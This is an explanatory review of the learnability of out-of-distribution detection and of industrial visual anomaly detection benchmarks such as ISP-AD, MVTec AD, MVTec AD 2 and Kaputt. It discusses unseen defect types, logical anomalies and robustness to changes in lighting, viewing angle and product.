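A real developer has a limited number of normal examples instead of a perfect model. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when such examples are enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both error rates and AUROC. Their results include anomaly detection as the case with a single normal class.

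In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call detection learnable if some training method approaches the best performance its model allows as the number of normal examples grows. The method must do so for every permitted pair of normal and anomalous sources, at a rate that does not depend on the pair. They also study a weaker version, in which some normal sources can require far more examples than others.

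The table lists assumptions of several of the theorems. "Separate" means no input can come from both the normal and the anomalous source. Fang and colleagues' results concern error rates.

| Permitted anomalies | Other assumptions | Learnable? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | The share of anomalies is unknown; the model can represent at least two ways of dividing inputs into normal and anomalous | No | Fang and colleagues |
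| Any that are separate | The model has limited flexibility, can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs | No | Fang and colleagues |
| Any that are separate | None about the model | No, even in the weaker version | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| Any that are separate | There are finitely many possible inputs; the model can represent almost every way of dividing them | Yes | Fang and colleagues |
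| Only those more than a fixed distance from all normal inputs | None about the model | Yes, in the weaker version | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| Only those more than a fixed distance from all normal inputs | The normal region has a known maximum width | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |

Overlap causes the failure in the first row. Suppose the camera cannot distinguish a harmless smear on a bottle from a crack. The detector makes fewer errors by accepting such bottles if cracks are rare on the line, and by rejecting them if cracks are common. The training images show only normal bottles, so the developer cannot tell from them which case applies. Garov and Chaudhuri note that if the developer knows the share of anomalies in advance, detection can be learnable despite some overlap.

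Excluding overlap isn't enough, because an anomaly can still lie arbitrarily close to a normal input. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the examples don't determine whether the inputs in a gap are normal. Fang and colleagues proved that learning fails in this setting for models with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a model can divide into two groups in every possible way, and it is finite for typical feed-forward neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a more flexible model would not help, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

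Learning becomes possible when the number of inputs is finite. Suppose there are ten equally common normal values and anomalies always take some other value. A detector that accepts only the values it saw in training never misses an anomaly, and after 50 examples its false positive rate averages 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The number of possible digital photographs is also finite, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. It is therefore unrealistic to train a detector by memorizing the normal ones.

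### What a minimum distance allows

A minimum distance between normal and anomalous inputs lets the detector accept inputs that are not among its training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure accepts every input that cannot be anomalous, given the training examples and the assumptions. If the minimum distance is known, the procedure accepts any input within that distance of a training example. PatchCore and other nearest-neighbour detectors use the same principle.

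Suppose normal rods are between 0.3 and 0.9 cm wide, and every anomalous rod differs in width from every normal one by more than 0.05 cm. A detector that accepts rods within 0.05 cm of a training example never misses an anomaly. It also never raises a false alarm if there is a training example in each of the 12 intervals of 0.05 cm between 0.3 and 0.9 cm.

The required number of examples can grow quickly with the number of features. Suppose the developer takes ten measurements of each rod, all with the same range, and defines the distance between two rods as the largest difference in any measurement. Covering every combination of intervals would then take 12¹⁰ examples, or about 62 billion. Real products need far fewer if their measurements vary together, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

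There may also be no minimum distance between normal items and anomalies. A rod 0.91 cm wide breaks the specification but is almost identical to an acceptable one, and scratches come in all lengths, including those just over a customer's limit. A minimum distance is much more plausible for a cat in a test of hotdogs than for a faint scratch on a bottle.

One alternative to assuming a minimum distance is to assume that the normal region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two normal inputs is also normal. If the normal data also have a density and anomalies are separate, detection is learnable in the weaker version. Convexity suits the widths of rods, since the detector can accept every width between the thinnest and thickest training examples. But it doesn't work for the pixels of photographs, because a blend of two hotdog photographs looks like a double exposure.

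Fang and colleagues also consider a world with finitely many possible sources of normal data. If inputs lie in a bounded region, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires the model to contain, for each normal source, a detector that comes as close as desired to both the lowest possible false positive rate and the highest possible recall, for all permitted anomalies at once.

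The ten anomalous sources that each produce one normal value violate this condition. To catch all of them, a detector would have to flag every normal input as well. If anomalies instead took only values above 9, one detector could catch them all without false alarms. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere. They are more optimistic about images that differ clearly from the training data in both category and style, like the far sets in *OpenOOD*.

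### When is a restricted test a fair test?

These theorems support restricting the anomalies, but they don't justify any particular test set. They rely on assumptions about distances, densities and the inputs a source can produce, whereas a test set restricts anomalies to nine other digits or a list of defects. A detector that does well on the nine digits may still accept a letter that resembles the normal digit.

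Critics of narrow tests have a point, and Garov and Chaudhuri give them some support by suggesting that detectors may succeed in practice partly because benchmarks have convenient properties. But removing every restriction would not produce a better test. If researchers averaged over all possible anomalies, as in the example with ten values, a carefully designed detector could score no better than random flagging.

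The two views conflict only when a restriction goes unstated or fails in use. A factory can often enforce its restrictions by keeping the camera in a fixed position, enclosing the line and running one product at a time. In printing, the production process limits which defects can occur. If the developer states these conditions, an engineer can check whether they still hold. The developer of a phone app has much less control. "Realistic photos only" is a prediction about how people will use the app, and someone can still point the camera at a drawing of a hotdog.

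An unstated restriction can also make a good test result misleading. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% on the kinds of defects in its test set, but those kinds make up only 80% of the defects on the production line. If its recall on the rest is 40%, its overall recall is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%. Testing on more images of the same kinds of defects would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't show that overall recall is lower.

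## Which factory defects fall outside what a detector was prepared for?

A detector can miss a defect because nobody prepared it for that kind of damage, or because the damage is too faint to stand out from acceptable variation. A single recall figure combines both kinds of miss, although they need different remedies. *ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025) describes one real production line in enough detail to distinguish the two kinds.

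The line makes a decorative car part by screen printing. A blade called a squeegee pushes ink through a stencil onto plastic foil, and the process repeats with other stencils and colours. Faults can arise at almost every step. No single kind of lighting reveals them all, so Krassnig and Gruber used three.

| Camera set-up | Lighting | Examples of visible defects | Defective test patches | Fault-free test patches |
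|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line-scan | light glances off the surface, away from the camera | fibres, printing faults | 95 | 1,470 |
| Area-scan | light reflects directly into the camera | scratches, dents, squeegee strokes | 74 | 1,916 |
| Second line-scan | light shines through the foil | pinholes, misaligned patterns | 96 | 382 |

Many defects are only a few pixels across, at about 75 micrometres per pixel. Krassnig and Gruber cut the images into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, so their recall figures are for patches, not whole parts.

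All the parts share one design and come from one site, though from several production batches. Before anyone photographed them, a quality engineer sorted them by the company's standards and left out borderline cases. This made the labels more reliable but removed the parts that a detector is most likely to get wrong, so recall on the production line would probably be lower than in the test.

The sorting also left some patches mislabelled. A machine-learning engineer later screened the test patches, but nobody screened the "fault-free" patches that trained the main classifier. Krassnig and Gruber inspected 500 of these from the first line-scan set-up and estimated that 2–5% contained overlooked defects, ranging from borderline cases to obvious dust and fibres. That set-up had about 100,000 such patches, so by this estimate 2,000 to 5,000 defective patches were labelled "fault-free", while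 only 172 real defects were labelled correctly. Krassnig and Gruber saw no significant effect on training, which they attribute to the large number and variety of good patches, but they have not yet compared different rates of mislabelling.

### The restricted open set

Krassnig and Gruber question whether factory inspection is a fully open problem. Someone who knows a printing process can often name the causes of defects before seeing an example of each. New defects will still appear, but only of kinds that the process can cause. Krassnig and Gruber call this a restricted open set. If X is the set of all possible inputs and N is the region of normal ones, the set of defects D satisfies

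D ⊆ X \ N.

Every defect lies outside the normal region, but the set of possible defects, D, can be much smaller than everything outside that region. On a printing line, D would include the marks left by a torn stencil, even if no stencil had ever torn, but not a photograph of a cat. A closed-set classifier needs a complete list of defect classes from the start, but here the full extent of D is initially unknown.

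This replaces the default guess, that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, with a more informed one. But the definition gives no way to check whether an input belongs to D, and Krassnig and Gruber leave a more detailed version to future work. They also exclude anything unrelated to the process, such as a glove on the conveyor belt, even though such objects can still appear in front of the camera and so belong to the actual unknown space.

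Others describe factory defects as less predictable. *EfficientAD* (2023), which introduced a fast detector for industrial images, says that developers often face the challenge of not knowing in advance what types of defects will occur or where. Cheng and colleagues also stress how varied and unpredictable defects are. Both descriptions are compatible with a restricted open set, because an engineer can know what causes a defect without knowing what it will look like. For example, an engineer may know that a squeegee can leave a streak, but not how the streak will look under each lamp. The set D can also grow when the factory changes its ink, foil or machinery.

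### Training on synthetic defects

Krassnig and Gruber first trained a classifier without any real defects. A program drew a synthetic defect on half of the fault-free patches. It traced a random path, gave it a random texture, altered the patch using the textured path, and rejected the result if the defect was too hard to see. An expert looked at up to 100 synthetic defects per dataset and adjusted the program's settings.

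The program can imitate dots, fibres and other small or thin marks, which Krassnig and Gruber group as "points". Their "area" defects can spread across a patch and include misaligned patterns, grid defects and squeegee strokes. The program could not produce squeegee strokes, probably because a thin random path does not resemble a broad streak. The strokes also appear where the foil's direct reflection fades, which makes their contrast hard to imitate. Grid defects were less of a problem because they contain dot-like details similar to the synthetic ones.

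Krassnig and Gruber then mixed real defects into the training data, at an average of four in every batch of 128 patches.

| Camera set-up | Real defects available for training | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line-scan | none | 76.8% | 0.7% |
| First line-scan | 10, both groups | 84.2% | 0.1% |
| First line-scan | 172, both groups | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| Area-scan | none | 62.2% | 0.6% |
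| Area-scan | 9 point defects | 66.2% | 0.3% |
| Area-scan | 9 area defects | 91.9% | 0.4% |
| Area-scan | 9, both groups | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| Area-scan | 146, both groups | 97.3% | 0.2% |

On the second line-scan images, where the defects stand out clearly, training on synthetic defects alone was already close to perfect.

### Why the classifier missed defects

On the area-scan images, the classifier trained only on synthetic defects found 36 of the 41 point defects (88%) but only 10 of the 33 area defects (30%). Most of the 28 defective patches it missed showed a kind of damage that the synthetic examples did not cover.

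The first line-scan images show the opposite pattern. The classifier found 43 of the 49 area defects (88%) but only 30 of the 46 point defects (65%), although the program was designed to imitate point defects. With all 172 real defects in training, it still missed four patches, all with point defects. Many point defects are tiny and have little contrast with the printed pattern, so faintness is a more likely explanation for the misses than unfamiliarity.

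A statistical comparison had given only limited evidence that the synthetic point defects were realistic. Krassnig and Gruber used the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a pretrained network and is lower when the sets are more alike. The distance was about 54 to 57 between synthetic and real defects, and about 54 between two sets of real defects. But a fibre a few pixels wide has little influence on the features of a whole patch, and the two real sets contained only 52 and 46 patches. They recommend comparing smaller crops around the defects in future.

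The choice of network also affected how much the classifier learned from the same synthetic defects. Krassnig and Gruber compared five networks on the first line-scan images using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. When the networks were trained without real defects, the coefficient ranged from 0.74 for ResNet-50 to 0.92 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer design.

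Adding real defects to the training data mainly helped the classifier find defects of the same kind. On the area-scan images, it found three more defective patches after training with nine added point defects, and 22 more with nine added area defects. Area defects were no longer unseen once the training data included them, although Krassnig and Gruber describe the result as better generalization to previously unseen defects. The experiment shows that a few examples can prepare a classifier for a new kind of defect after someone has noticed and labelled it, but it provides little evidence that the classifier would find the next new kind.

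Synthetic defects were still useful when real ones were scarce. With nine real area defects in the training data, the Matthews coefficient on the area-scan images was 0.91 with synthetic defects added and 0.56 without them. With about 36 or more real defects of both groups, training without synthetic defects worked at least as well.

### How reliable are these figures?

Krassnig and Gruber had too few defects for a separate validation set, so they used the test set to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. They also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. A factory can't tune a detector on defects it hasn't seen yet, so all the recall figures are probably somewhat too high.

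This tuning benefited every row of the table, so it is unlikely to explain the rise from 46 to 69 detected patches on the area-scan images. Smaller differences mean much less. For example, recall on those images was 95.9% with 36 real defects and 94.6% with 73, a difference of one patch.

Some area-scan patches show the same defect in different positions, so the 74 defective patches contain fewer than 74 separate defects. Krassnig and Gruber drew the real training defects at random only once, and they expect the results to vary with another draw. The test also covers only the kinds of defects they managed to collect.

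### Would training without known defects avoid the problem?

In principle, a detector that learns only from normal parts could flag any kind of defect. Krassnig and Gruber tested four such detectors on the same images. None was trained on real defects, although one of them, GLASS, creates artificial anomalies.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Recall (false positive rate), first line-scan | Recall (false positive rate), area-scan |
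|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | how badly a small network imitates a pretrained one | 82.1% (0.3%) | 28.4% (1.7%) |
| U-Flow | estimated density of the image's features | 75.8% (1.2%) | 52.7% (2.1%) |
| GLASS | boundary between normal and artificially altered features | 92.6% (1.0%) | 48.6% (4.7%) |
| DDAD | error in reconstructing the image | 63.2% (2.4%) | 55.4% (5.1%) |

On the first line-scan images, GLASS found more defects than the classifier trained on synthetic defects, but had a slightly higher false positive rate. On the area-scan images, all four detectors found fewer defects than that classifier and produced more false positives. They had particular trouble with squeegee strokes. One likely reason is that reflections vary widely between acceptable parts, so a streak of unusual brightness does not stand out.

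The comparison is not entirely fair to these detectors, because they were run with mostly default settings and trained on at most 500 patches. Still, a detector that could in principle flag any kind of defect can miss about half the defects. A high AUROC can hide these misses. U-Flow's AUROC on the area-scan images was 92.4%, but its recall at the chosen threshold was only 52.7%.

### Defect types withheld from training

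Researchers can test how a detector handles new kinds of defects by withholding some types from its training data. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, gave detectors normal images and either one or ten examples of a single anomaly type, then tested them on the other types. They compared the results with those of KDAD, which trains only on normal images.

Training on known defects sometimes made a method worse at detecting other defects. With ten colour defects on carpet as the known examples, one method had an AUROC of 46.7% on the other carpet defects, slightly below chance, while KDAD scored 78.7%. Ding and colleagues write that existing methods of this type did worse than KDAD on most datasets, but the averages they report are more mixed. Given ten known anomalies, the four existing methods beat KDAD in 15 of 24 comparisons across six datasets. Ding and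 colleagues' own method beat KDAD on all six. However, KDAD was a fairly weak baseline, averaging only 86.1% on MVTec AD, where PatchCore reaches about 99%.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, ran a similar test on three-dimensional scans of washers, pins, screws and nuts from production lines. The defects were bulges, hollows, scratches, scars and deformations. The detector saw examples of only some of these types in training and had to find the others. The paper mentions 20 kinds of parts, but its sample counts and results cover 15.

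Trained on normal scans alone, the detector had an AUROC of 83.08% for recognising defective parts of an unfamiliar type. The full method, with five known defects per class and additional simulated ones, reached 84.39%. With ten known defects per class, it scored 82.74%. The standard deviations were between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so the known defects made little difference. They did help the detector locate the damage, as AUROC for individual points on the surface rose from 69.18% with normal scans to 70.52% with five known defects per class and 76.29% with ten.

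The scoring rule suggests why the benefit was small. The detector stores features of normal parts and of known or simulated defects. If s_N is a feature's distance from the nearest normal example and s_A is its distance from the nearest stored defect, both slightly adjusted for neighbouring examples, its score is

(1 − 0.3·s_A)·s_N.

Suppose two defects are equally far from normal, with s_N = 1 (the distances in this example are invented). The one that resembles a stored defect (s_A = 0.5) scores 0.85, while the one unlike any stored defect (s_A = 2) scores 0.4. At the same distance from normal, the rule therefore scores familiar kinds of damage higher, although an unfamiliar defect can still score above a normal part.

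### When every part looks normal

A product can also be defective without visible damage. For example, a machine might pack two undamaged long screws in a bag that should contain one long and one short. Researchers call this a logical anomaly, whereas a scratch or dent is a structural anomaly.

PatchCore would probably accept this bag, because every patch of the extra long screw closely matches one of its stored patches. *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2024) explains that the patches still count as normal and only their combination is wrong.

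Most inspection datasets concentrate on structural defects. *LogiCo* (2026) points out that MVTec AD does include some missing or misplaced components among its cables and transistors. *VID-AD* (2026) describes MVTec LOCO as the first dataset to include logical anomalies systematically. MVTec LOCO has 3,644 images in five categories, and MVTec dates it to a 2022 paper. *PUAD* (2024) reports that conventional detectors were good at finding the dataset's structural anomalies but poor at finding its logical ones.

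*Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) compares its method with three earlier ones. The table gives their AUROC on logical anomalies alone.

| Category | Calibrated fusion | PSAD | SINBAD | GCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bag | 77.2% | 99.3% | 81.1% | 56.0% |
| Splicing connectors | 86.5% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| Pushpins | 89.2% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 97.5% |
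| Juice bottle | 92.7% | 99.1% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Breakfast box | 99.4% | 100.0% | 97.7% | 87.0% |
| Average | 89.0% | 98.1% | 91.2% | 86.0% |

GCAD ranked the juice bottles perfectly but did little better than chance on the screw bags. PSAD did best on average, but it needs extra supervision about the parts in each product. The calibrated fusion method scored 95.9% on structural anomalies in the same dataset, about seven points higher than on logical ones. *SALAD* (2025), which models how parts make up an image, reached 96.1% on MVTec LOCO overall.

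These results suggest that the main difficulty is how a detector represents the image. *ObjectCore* (2026) represents an image as a collection of objects and matches them with the objects in the most similar normal image. In the screw example, it would have to pair one of the two long screws with a short one in the normal image, and the poor match would reveal the error.

Other methods train on synthetic logical anomalies, which have the same problem as the squeegee strokes. *LogicAL* (2024) warns that detectors trained only on synthetic structural defects are vulnerable to logical ones. Similarly, if a developer simulates missing screws but not swapped ones, the detector may be unprepared for a swap.

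Logical anomalies fit within a restricted open set, since packing and assembly machines can cause them. Krassnig and Gruber mention another dataset, VAD, which contains piezoelectric components from real production, some with a misplaced wire or solder joint. An engineer could easily predict such a fault, but that does not help if the detector's features leave out how the parts are arranged.

Normal images may also leave the rule unclear. If the long screw lies to the left of the short one in every training image, the images don't show whether this position is required or a coincidence. A detector that learns the arrangement may reject a correctly packed bag because its screws are swapped.

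## What happens when acceptable products look different from the training images?

A detector raises a false alarm if it rejects a correctly packed bag because the screws have swapped places. New lighting, a new background or a new angle can also cause a false alarm on an acceptable product. The specification permits all of these variations, but the detector has learned only those in its training images.

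MVTec AD contains few acceptable products that look different from the training images. Diaz-Bone, Caraballo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision*, point out that its objects are typically centred, aligned and similar in size. They lie on plain backgrounds in even light, and the camera stays in one place. Under these conditions, published image AUROCs reach 99.9%.

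Scores this high make detectors hard to compare. The toothbrush category has 12 good and 30 defective test images, which make 360 pairs. Ranking one pair wrongly lowers the average over all 15 categories by about 0.02 percentage points, so the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% could come from five or six pairs of toothbrushes. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, make the same complaint about scores for locating defects, because the leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point and results vary randomly between training runs.

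### New backgrounds

Diaz-Bone and colleagues made a version of MVTec AD in which each object lies on a randomly chosen texture, and left the objects, defects and labels unchanged. They then ran six methods on the ten object categories.

| Method | Original backgrounds | Random textures | Change in points | Largest fall in one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1% | 96.3% | −1.8 | 11.1 (transistor) |
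| PaDiM | 96.9% | 88.3% | −8.6 | 22.2 (toothbrush) |
| PatchCore | 98.2% | 89.1% | −9.1 | 19.2 (transistor) |
| FRE | 97.3% | 80.8% | −16.5 | 29.9 (screw) |
| Reverse Distillation | 97.4% | 80.9% | −16.5 | 34.1 (pill) |
| MMR | 97.2% | 80.5% | −16.8 | 32.7 (capsule) |

The best and worst methods were 1.3 points apart on the original images and almost 16 points apart on the textured ones. The three methods whose scores fell most, FRE, Reverse Distillation and MMR, all score an image by how badly they reconstruct its features, but six methods are too few to show that reconstruction caused the larger drops.

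The measure used in the results table is not labeled, but it is probably pixel-level AUROC. If so, the scores reflect every patch of background that a detector wrongly marks as damaged, but they don't measure how many good products a factory would reject. Diaz-Bone and colleagues noticed false signals from the background, especially in the corners of the images.

The altered dataset keeps the original split into training and test images and is meant as a drop-in replacement, so the training images probably had random backgrounds too. If so, the detectors were trained on many different textures and still did not learn that the background is irrelevant. Training on normal images alone does not teach them this, because nothing in those images separates the product from its surroundings.

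Few factories would place every bottle on a different texture, so this is a severe test. A milder one uses AeBAD-S, a dataset of aircraft engine blades with 521 training images and 1,639 test images. This test covers changes in background, lighting and viewing angle separately. The table gives image AUROC for four of the methods that Diaz-Bone and colleagues compare.

| Method | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewing angle |
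|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| MiniMaxAD | 86.3% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% |

A new background made little difference here, even to the two methods that lost more than 16 points on the random textures. A new viewing angle mattered much more. PatchCore lost 15 points and Reverse Distillation lost more than 10. A new angle changes the blade's shape in the image and shows different parts of its surface, which makes much more of the image unfamiliar. MiniMaxAD was unaffected, so a new angle does not always cause a large loss.

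### New lighting

Heckler-Kram and colleagues built MVTec AD 2 to be harder than its predecessor. It has more than 8,000 images of cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some objects are transparent or overlap, some vary a lot even when they are acceptable, and some defects are extremely small. The dataset first appeared in the 2025 VAND 3.0 competition. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025), the organisers' report, describes the competition as an attempt to bring industrial and academic research closer together.

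The dataset also tests how well detectors handle changes in lighting. According to MVTec, one hidden test set shows products in regular light, and another shows the same scenes in varied light. Since the products and defects are identical, any difference between a detector's two scores comes from the lighting.

*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists pixel-level F1 scores for eight methods on both hidden sets. The table shows six of the methods.

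| Method | F1, regular light | F1, varied light | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |

SuperAD, Zhang and colleagues' own method, is a memory-bank detector like PatchCore, but it uses a more powerful pretrained network and only 16 carefully chosen reference images per product. It has by far the highest F1 in both kinds of light. However, its developers chose its threshold using public test images that include defects and every kind of lighting, so it was already partly adjusted for the change in lighting.

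PatchCore's score fell very little, but it was already very low. MSFlow had the best score of the older methods in regular light and then lost more than half of it. MSFlow and U-Flow both estimate the density of an image's features, yet U-Flow handled new backgrounds better than any other method, so the type of method doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will handle a change.

Zhang and colleagues also write that MSFlow's score on another measure, AU-PRO, fell by 51.1%. AU-PRO is the share of each damaged region that a detector marks, averaged over all regions and a range of thresholds. The range ends where the detector wrongly marks a fixed share of the undamaged pixels, usually 30%. Heckler-Kram and colleagues consider this limit too lenient for industrial inspection and use 5%. A perfect detector scores 100% with either limit, and random marking would score about 2.5% with the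 5% limit.

The 51.1% in *SuperAD* is almost certainly a share of the original score rather than percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify. Heckler-Kram and colleagues found that every method they tested averaged below 60%, so a fall of 51.1 points would have left MSFlow with less than 9%. MSFlow's F1 also fell by more than half, which was a drop of only 12.8 points.

### Which kinds of lighting cause trouble?

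In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), Liang and Osorio Rivera test the detector INP-Former and report results separately for each kind of light. INP-Former takes part of its definition of normal from the image it is inspecting. It summarises the image's main patterns as "prototypes", six by default, and uses them to reconstruct the image's features. A defect should not match the prototypes, so the detector should reconstruct it badly. If the light changes, the prototypes change too, which ought to help the detector handle the new light.

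INP-Former's image AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. New lighting accounts for only a small part of this drop, because the detector scored just 68.2% on the images taken in regular light. Across all lighting conditions, it scored 52.5% on cans and 46.1% on wall plugs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The next table shows how each score changed from regular light, in percentage points. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested both the default six prototypes and a single prototype. The four "shifts" are further lighting changes, which can differ between products.

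| Lighting | Image AUROC, six prototypes | Image AUROC, one prototype | AU-PRO, six prototypes | AU-PRO, one prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Underexposed | −4.0 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.1 |
| Shift 1 | −1.7 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −4.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Shift 3 | −2.5 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −1.4 |
| Shift 4 (vials only) | +12.0 | +6.7 | −13.2 | −8.9 |

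Underexposure lowered all four scores, while overexposure hardly changed them. Under the fourth shift, the detector got better at identifying defective vials but worse at locating the damage. SuperAD's results were also mixed in varied light, where its F1 for classifying whole images rose from 70.2% to 74.4% but its pixel-level F1 fell.

Individual figures in the table are unreliable because they come from a single training run, and each product has only 15 defective and 4 to 12 normal images in each kind of light. Also, a detector that already performs at about chance level on cans and wall plugs can't get much worse at them.

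These comparisons leave out how a change in lighting affects a fixed threshold, which would matter in a factory. Suppose good items score 0.2 and defective ones 0.5 in regular light, while in dim light good items score 0.6 and defective ones 0.9. AUROC is 100% in each light, but a threshold of 0.4 would reject every good item in dim light. Pooling the images from both kinds of light lowers AUROC to 75%, because good items in dim light score higher than defective ones in regular light.

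INP-Former's results suggest a mild form of this problem. With six prototypes, its image AUROC averages roughly 67% when calculated separately for each lighting condition, but 63.4% when all the images of a product are pooled.

### Training on every view and every light

One remedy is to include more kinds of light and more angles in the training images. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how far this helps. Its dataset, M²AD, has 119,880 images of 999 objects, including toy cars, dice and teapots, each photographed on a turntable from 12 angles in 10 kinds of light.

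A defect can become invisible when the lighting or angle changes. For this reason, in one of their two tests, Cao and colleagues kept only the images in which a network trained on labelled defects could find the damage. This excluded about a quarter of the images of damaged objects. A change in lighting can therefore cause missed defects as well as false alarms, and a fall in AUROC does not show which increased.

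Even on the images that passed, the detectors did much worse than on MVTec AD. Dinomaly had the highest image AUROC, 81.3%, compared with 99.6% on MVTec AD. INP-Former scored 67.3% and MSFlow 60.5%.

The training images covered all 120 combinations of angle and light, but that was not enough. Each additional angle or kind of light widens the range of images a detector must accept, and a small scratch in one image may look much like a harmless reflection in another.

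The small size of the defects is another likely reason. Some cover only about four pixels once an image is reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. Doubling the width and height of the images raised Dinomaly's AUROC from 83.0% to 88.3% in Cao and colleagues' other test, which combined each detector's results for the ten photographs taken from the same angle. The objects and damage in M²AD also differ from those in MVTec AD, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of light and angle alone.

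### New products

A factory can also introduce a product that was not in its detector's training images. Liang and Osorio Rivera tested a version of INP-Former trained on Real-IAD, a dataset of 30 other products. Without further training, its image AUROC was 69.2% on MVTec AD and 51.5% on VisA. Retraining about 5% of the network on normal images of the new products raised the scores to 98.2% and 94.4%. A developer can therefore adapt a detector to a new product if they can photograph enough good examples of it.

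Online retailers often can't do this. Amazon's warehouses handle millions of products, and most of them pass the camera only a few times. *Kaputt* (2025) introduced a dataset from this setting, with 238,421 images of 48,376 products. The camera points straight down into a tray inside an enclosed station, where the lighting hardly changes. But the items lie in the tray in any position, and no product in the test set appears in the training set.

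About 100,000 of the images have labels, and about 29,000 of these show damage such as dents, tears, open boxes, spills or missing pieces. Three people judged each labelled image, and the majority decided its label. A detector receives one to three reference images of the product it is inspecting. Nobody labelled the reference images, so a few show damaged items or different packaging.

The table compares several methods.

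| Method | Information about the task | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 50.0% | 1.1% |
| WinCLIP | reference images and written descriptions | 52.4% | 1.6% |
| PatchCore | reference images | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| CLIP | written descriptions | 56.1% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | instructions and five examples of damage | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| PatchCore with a retrained network | reference images and labelled training images | 60.1% | 2.4% |
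| ViT-S classifier | labelled training images | 94.3% | 59.4% |

*Kaputt* states in its abstract that anomaly detection methods do not surpass 56.96%, but the model that scored 56.96% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 that newer models have since replaced. PatchCore and WinCLIP, the two anomaly detectors that used reference images without further training, scored slightly lower. PatchCore passed 56.96% only after the researchers retrained its network on labelled damage.

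The ViT-S classifier did not use the reference images. It learned what damage usually looks like from about 85,000 labelled images. It reached 94.3% AUROC, so the photographs contain enough information to recognise most damage, even on unfamiliar products. It still performed poorly on unusual items, such as packaging with a hole printed on it. It also needed many examples of damage, and its AUROC fell to 74.4% when only 1% of the training images showed damage.

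Adding the reference images made the trained classifiers worse. One dropped from 92.5% to 84.3%. With the references, it averaged the features of all the images for an item, which may have blurred the difference between the damaged item and its references.

These results date from 2025 and are best treated as a starting point. In April and May 2026, researchers could compete in the VAND 4.0 challenge, using any model, on MVTec AD 2 and on Kaputt 2, an extension of the original dataset. Scores on Kaputt 2 would not be directly comparable with the 2025 scores, because the images are different.

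### Why did the detectors fail on Kaputt?

The researchers examined 50 of PatchCore's false alarms and attributed 42 of them to differences between the item and its reference images, such as a new position or different packaging. Such errors are to be expected from PatchCore's design. If the three references show a box from the front and the item arrives face down, the patches on its back have no close match among the stored patches. On MVTec AD, by contrast, PatchCore has hundreds of images of a typical product, nearly all from the same side.

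PatchCore missed defects for a different reason. In 40 of the 50 missed defects that the researchers examined, the damage was subtle. This also fits PatchCore's design, because an unfamiliar but harmless patch can easily score higher than a small dent.

These counts explain PatchCore's errors on Kaputt, but not the whole difference between its scores on Kaputt and MVTec AD. Kaputt differs from MVTec AD in the positions of the items, the range of products, the number and quality of the reference images, and the definition of damage. The researchers did not vary these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how many points of the difference each one accounts for.

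Bad reference images can't explain the low scores of CLIP and Claude, which received none. The labels are not the main reason for the low scores either, although they include minor damage that the dataset's own definition calls "potentially acceptable". When the researchers counted only major damage, PatchCore's average precision (roughly the share of its alarms that are genuine) was 17.8%, compared with 14.0% for random scores and 91.5% for the ViT-S classifier.

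The effects of position and product range are harder to separate. A detector trained on hundreds of photographs of one box could learn how it looks from every side. A warehouse that handles the box only a few times won't have that many photographs, so each new position is likely to be unfamiliar to the detector.

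## Does the same gap appear outside factories?

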